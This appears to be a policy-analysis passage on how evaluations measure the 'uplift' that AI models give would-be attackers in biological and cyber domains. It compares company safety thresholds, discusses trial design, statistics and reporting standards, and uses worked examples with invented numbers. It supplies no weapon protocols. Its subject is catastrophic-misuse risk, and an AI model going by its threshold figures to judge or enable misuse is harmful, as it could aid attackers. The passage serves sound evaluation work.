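A user working with the model outscores the model alone whenever (1 − M) × f is greater than M × w. Suppose that M is 50%. A novice who fixes 5% of the errors and spoils 30% of the right answers scores about 38%, while an expert who fixes 40% of the errors and spoils 5% of the right answers scores about 68%, so M is an upper limit only for the novice. If M were 95%, the same expert would score about 92% and would do better to leave the answers alone. The model-alone score is safest as an upper limit when the model already makes few mistakes. When the model is mediocre, its low score understates what the people best able to correct it can achieve with it. In the earlier bird-classification experiment, pairs scored 90%, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

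A model-alone score doesn't work for physical tasks. A chatbot with no access to a laboratory scores zero at growing a virus, even if people can succeed with its help. Evaluators can score the model's written protocol instead, but that doesn't measure whether a user would succeed. A novice may be unable to carry out a good protocol, and an experienced technician may notice and fix the flaw in a bad one.

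The "most skilled user" is also a poor worst case for measuring uplift. In the invented trial, experts had the highest success rate with the model but did worse with it than without it, while trained people gained the most. A team that tested only experts would conclude that the model gave no uplift and would miss the two groups that benefited.

A better version of the proposal takes the largest uplift among all the users under consideration. If S is the set of user types, then

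worst-case uplift = the maximum of t(u) over all u in S

This has an advantage over an average because it doesn't require knowing how common each type is. If no type in S gains more than 5 points, no mixture of those types can gain more than 5 points on average. When one success could kill thousands of people, it also makes sense to care about the person who gains most, however rare.

But the result still depends on who is in S. In the invented trial, the maximum is 15 points if S includes trained people and 8 if it doesn't. If S included every conceivable user, the maximum would be about 100 points for almost any source of information. Someone might have the equipment, skill and materials for an attack and lack only one fact, and a model that supplied it might raise their chance of success from 0 to 100%. A library book could do the same if the comparison group had no access to it. The maximum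 can distinguish a dangerous model from a library only if S is limited to people who might plausibly exist and attempt an attack. Deciding who they are takes knowledge of the world outside the model, so the maximum still depends on users through the choice of S.

A maximum is also harder to estimate than an average. Suppose a trial includes ten types of user, each type truly gains 5 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest of the ten estimates will average about 13 points, purely because the team has picked the luckiest result. Testing more types increases this overestimate unless each group is larger. A team can reduce the problem by naming the groups it is worried about before the trial and repeating the test on whichever group gains most.

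### Responsibility for foreseeable users

Developers could use the claim that uplift depends on the user as an excuse. After an attack, a developer might say that the uplift came from the attacker's training and that the same model does little for most people. Both claims could be true without clearing the developer of blame. If a company sells a painkiller that it knows to be dangerous to people with a common allergy, it can't defend itself by saying that the harm depends on the allergy, because it knew that such people would take the drug.

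Developers also control much of what the profile depends on. They choose the interface and the safeguards, and decide whether to sell access to anyone with a credit card or only to approved institutions. Blaming the attacker doesn't reduce the developer's share of the blame, because the attack may have needed both the model and the person, just as a shooting may need both an angry man and his gun.

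A claim that ignores users can be just as convenient for a developer. "Our model gives no uplift" may be an honest summary of a trial of novices, or of a group in which gains and losses cancelled out. Publishing the profile makes this evasion harder. Once a developer has reported that trained people gain 15 points, it can hardly call misuse by a trained person unforeseeable. That gives developers a reason not to test trained people, so a developer should also be responsible for misuse by groups it could easily have tested but chose not to. The banned accounts that Anthropic analysed are one guide to which groups those are.

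No developer can plan for the one person in the world who lacks exactly the fact its model supplies. But the range of foreseeable users is much wider for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't close an attacker's account or strengthen the safeguards on copies that people already have. Those users include people who will remove the safeguards.

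## How safety thresholds and reports state uplift

A developer that takes responsibility for foreseeable users has to decide who those users are. AI companies partly answer this in their safety policies, which set thresholds, the capability levels at which a company promises stronger protections. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, lists dangers similar to those in the company policies. These documents differ in how they describe the people who might misuse a model, so a trial that bears directly on one threshold may be weak evidence about another.

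### Who the thresholds describe

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of danger, including biological and chemical weapons. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, quotes the definition of "High" capability in this area. A model reaches this level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" and compares the model's help with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

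The definition specifies a user, a baseline and an outcome, but its description of the user is vague. A "basic" background could mean one university course, which was the minimum for the students in OpenAI's 2024 trial, or it could mean a degree. Read literally, the definition sets a minimum level of expertise but no maximum, so it would include a professor of virology but exclude the ten people without a technical background whom the Scale AI study counted as novices. Fortune (2025) explained "novice uplift" as help for people with limited scientific knowledge, which would include those ten.

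The table sets this definition beside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the EU code.

| Text | Who gets the help | How much help |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help that enables them to create known threats |
| Anthropic, CB-1 (2026) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining known weapons and using them |
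| Anthropic, CB-2 (2026) | Attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | Significant help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes |
| Google DeepMind, first CBRN level (September 2025) | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| EU code (July 2025) | Malicious actors | Significantly lower barriers to entry, or significantly greater impact |

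OpenAI's threshold and CB-1 define users by education, while DeepMind's defines them by resources. Someone with no scientific training but enough money to hire a technician would fall outside OpenAI's definition of a novice, yet might fall within DeepMind's range. The EU code doesn't specify a skill level. It covers both lower barriers, which matter most to people who could not have carried out an attack before, and greater impact, which matters most to people who already could. Each company sets its own thresholds under the code.

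"Meaningful" and "significant" don't specify an amount of uplift. Anthropic used numbers in its threat analysis for Claude Opus 4, but someone reading only the threshold would not know whether doubling a novice's score counts. The wording also conflates help with success, even though a model could help a novice a great deal, by taking them from nothing to a half-finished protocol, without the novice obtaining a weapon.

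OpenAI's fixed baseline avoids the "boiling frog" problem because small gains from successive models add up. But nobody can give a comparison group the internet of 2021. Anthropic has tried something similar with "2023 level online resources", and McCaslin and colleagues point out that search engines now include AI and that AI writes some of the pages in their results. A comparison group on today's internet therefore gets some help from AI, which tends to shrink the measured uplift. With a fixed baseline, the uplift measured for the newest model also includes what people already got from earlier models. That is appropriate for deciding whether protections are needed at all, but it doesn't show how much danger one more release would add. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* criticizes many thresholds for not specifying whether the people in the comparison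 already have AI.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks if it removes bottlenecks to larger operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The threshold doesn't specify who is using the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that models might massively boost human attackers before they automate anything. A chat assistant that doubled every criminal's output would be an example.

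In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had met the higher "Critical" threshold. The company says that "with the right tools and access", Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A threshold for a model that needs so little guidance can reasonably leave out the user's skill. But someone still has to supply the tools and access, which a spy agency can do more easily than a teenager. The wording may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the framework was on its way.

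### Whom the companies tested

Anthropic judged in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview did not meet the CB-2 threshold. The typical attacker for that threshold is a team with money and expert support, but most of the human evidence came from PhD-level biologists and other specialists working individually. A funded team could divide the work, hire people with the skills it lacked and continue for months.

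Anthropic may well be right, because its specialists probably knew more than many members of such a team would. But its conclusion combines a measurement with a judgement. Biologists working individually did not produce a viable plan with the model, and Anthropic believes that a team would not gain enough from it to cross the threshold. Stating these separately would let readers accept the measurement and question the judgement.

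For CB-1 the mismatch is reversed, because the people tested were PhD-level biologists and the threshold describes people with a science degree. The biologists know more, so their failure to write a complete protocol suggests that less trained people would also fail. It doesn't show that less trained people would gain less from the model, because they start from a lower baseline. To measure uplift, a company has to test the people its threshold describes.

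### What practitioners advise

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. Only one worked for an AI company, so their advice comes mainly from outside the companies that write system cards. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed dealt with worst-case misuse, and the researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 at all.

The interviewees suggested four ways to handle differences in AI literacy, or skill at using AI: recruiting only people with a certain level of skill, balancing the groups by earlier experience, training everyone, or adjusting the results afterwards. A trial that admits only skilled users estimates the gain for skilled users, while one that balances its groups estimates the average gain across the mix of people it recruited. If a report says only that it "accounted for AI experience", readers can't tell which of these it estimated. McCaslin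 and colleagues warn that if only the AI group takes a training course, the course may also teach its members some biology, which would inflate the measured uplift. They suggest giving the course to both groups, as Active Site did.

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees want developers to deal with changing models by keeping a fixed version available for the whole of a study and labelling every version. If an update reaches everyone at the same time, the comparison between the groups can still be fair, but the result then describes a series of models rather than the one named in the study's title. The interviewees also propose that researchers in each field deal with shifting baselines by agreeing on standard packages of what the comparison group may use. Two studies with the same package would be easier to compare, and readers could see when the package had become outdated.

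McCaslin and colleagues designed the STREAM reporting standard for exam-style tests of models. They cover human trials only in an appendix, which gives provisional advice drawn from interviews. They recommend that researchers report how they defined "novice" in practice, how they recruited participants, and what participants already knew about the subject and about AI. They also recommend reporting any training participants received, the models used, whether safeguards were on, any extra tools, and what researchers did to stop the comparison group from using AI.

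The appendix warns against relying on participants chosen for convenience. Staff of an AI company may be more technically skilled than many attackers, and people with security clearances may know more about the field. The first concern applies to Meta's hacking trial, which used 62 of its own employees. The trial's "novices" had technical backgrounds, so a report that called them novices without mentioning this would mislead readers worried about teenage attackers.

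*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared companies' reports with the STREAM reporting standard but left out human trials, which the standard doesn't yet cover. Outsiders can therefore grade how well a company describes a multiple-choice test, but they have no agreed checklist for human trials, which come closest to measuring what the thresholds describe.

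The need for secrecy partly excuses leaving details out of a report. Details of a task could help an attacker, and Paskov and colleagues suggest giving the full account to a limited audience and a shorter one to the public. But facts about the users are mostly harmless. For example, reporting that nine people with biology degrees had two days and had used chatbots for a year would not help anyone make a weapon.

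*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes replacing the phrase "human uplift study" with a description that names the AI system, the human outcome, the population and the counterfactual (what people would otherwise have used). Findings should also include the effect size, its confidence interval, the study period and where more evidence is needed. If a claim can't be put into this form, it probably goes beyond what the study supports. The template is good, but researchers should add to the description the safeguards and how much practice the users have had with AI.

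Under the same guidelines, a claim of a new effect of AI should have a P value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This reduces false alarms, but a study then needs about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Missing a real effect is more serious in a misuse trial than in most fields because it could mean releasing a dangerous model without enough protection. A safety team therefore has reason to act on weaker evidence than it would need for a scientific claim.

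Reports also go out of date. Companies released four new leading models while Active Site ran its trial. Luca Righetti, in a personal post for METR, proposes running large trials "perhaps twice annually", outside the rush before each release. Each trial would cover several models and check whether the quicker tests that companies run on every model still predict what people can do. Two trials a year at Active Site's price would cost $3.8 million. Righetti puts the cost of two leading biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and he thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money.

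His proposal suits models that a developer can still restrict after release, but not models that anyone can download, because a trial that finds a problem four months later comes too late. If a trial tests several models together and participants can use all of them, it can't show which one helped.

### Two findings, fully stated

Active Site's result often shrinks to "AI did not significantly help novices in the lab". A full statement is much longer:

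A trial in the summer of 2025 included 153 people, most of them undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. After a four-hour course in using AI, they worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 156 hours over eight weeks. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the newest AI models without safety classifiers, and 76 to use the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed three tasks that model the work of making a virus, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference of −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly −10 to +7). The trial did not test trained biologists, people with long practice in using AI, or later models.

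The interval, which comes from a standard approximation for small counts, includes an increase of 7 points. An increase that large would have doubled the novices' success rate, so "no significant effect" does not rule out a doubling.

The headline from Scale AI and SecureBio was that models made novices "4.16× more accurate". *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, repeats the figure without mentioning that it is an odds ratio. A full statement would be:

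In a study run in 2025, 57 people who reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with time limits of 1.5 to 13 hours per task. Ten had no technical background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who could program, were randomly assigned to work either with or without AI throughout. People with the internet and several AI models, with safeguards on, were right about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for people with the internet alone. The odds ratio was 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study did not test laboratory work or experts using AI.

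The two headlines seem to contradict each other. The review suggests that models may help more with digital work than with physical work, which is plausible, but the full statements include other differences that could contribute. The studies differed in their participants' backgrounds, the time allowed and the safeguards in place, and one counted finished laboratory tasks while the other counted right answers.

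Few readers will finish a paragraph like these, so a report also needs a short version that states who the users were and what they were compared with. For Active Site, it could read, "Four of 77 novices with AI completed a set of virus-related laboratory tasks in eight weeks, compared with five of 76 using only the internet." This is longer than the usual headline, but it specifies novices, so readers are less likely to apply the result to experts.

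### Weighting by number and intent

Even a perfectly stated effect describes one person's chances, whereas a threshold is supposed to limit the danger from everyone who might attack. Let n(u) be the number of people of type u and i(u) the share of them who would attempt an attack. If the model doesn't change who tries, then

extra successes = Σ n(u) × i(u) × t(u)

Suppose, using invented numbers, there are 10 million novices, of whom one in 10,000 would attempt an attack, and 10,000 experts, of whom one in 1,000 would. That makes 1,000 novice attackers and 10 expert ones.

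| | Attackers | Success without the model | Success with it | Ratio | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 5 | 0.4 |
| Experts | 10 | 5% | 10% | 2 | 0.5 |

The novices' chances of success rise fivefold and the experts' only double, but the ten experts add more expected successes than the thousand novices. A company that tested only novices would find the larger ratio but miss more than half of the added expected successes, and one that tested only experts would miss the 0.4 added by novices. If an expert's attack also did more damage than a novice's, the experts' share of the added harm would be even larger.

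The ranking depends heavily on the guesses. With 1,250 novice attackers instead of 1,000, the two groups would add the same number of successes, and with 2,000 the novices would add 0.8. Nobody knows these numbers to within a factor of two. Paskov and colleagues observe that policy decisions often depend more on rare or hostile behaviour than on average effects, and rare behaviour is the hardest for researchers to count.

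A trial also could not measure success rates this low. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.01% to 0.05%, researchers would need about 29,000 novices in each group. To detect the experts' rise from 5% to 10%, they would need about 430 experts in each group, which is still far more than any biology trial has recruited. Researchers instead use easier, harmless tasks and then estimate what the results imply for a real attack. A report should therefore separately state the effect that the trial measured, the conversion from its task to a real attack, and the assumed number of attackers. Readers who disagree with that number can then substitute their own and still use the trial's results.

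### A single trigger

Regulators may find a table of effects for different users impractical, because it doesn't settle whether a company must add protections before a release. A rule could settle this by naming a single reference user, even though real users differ. For example, the reference user could be someone with a biology degree, no laboratory experience and six months of daily practice with AI, who has eight weeks to finish a harmless stand-in task. The company would have to add protections if such people's success rate was at least 10 percentage points higher with the model than with the internet without AI.

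Car safety regulators similarly tested cars with a dummy the size of an average man. The tests were repeatable and the rule was clear, but a car could pass and still protect a small woman badly. A threshold based on a reference user can likewise miss the danger from other users. In the invented trial from the beginning, novices gained 8 points and trained people gained 15, so a 10-point threshold for novices would not have been reached. This may happen in practice, since *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

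A rule could name three reference users and apply if the model gives any of them enough uplift. Each user would need a separate test, and each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of failing each of three independent tests, it has a 14% chance of failing at least one. Stricter tests would reduce that chance but require larger trials.

The rule could instead use the weighted total, as DeepMind's reference to expected harm seems to suggest. That would cover all users, but a company could stay below the limit by assuming fewer attackers. A threshold for a named type of user is narrower but much easier to check, so it is the better legal trigger, combined with a duty to publish whatever the company knows about other users. Regulators would also have to revisit the choice of user, because a trigger based on beginners would focus on the wrong group if most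 of the accounts that companies ban for misuse turned out to belong to trained people.
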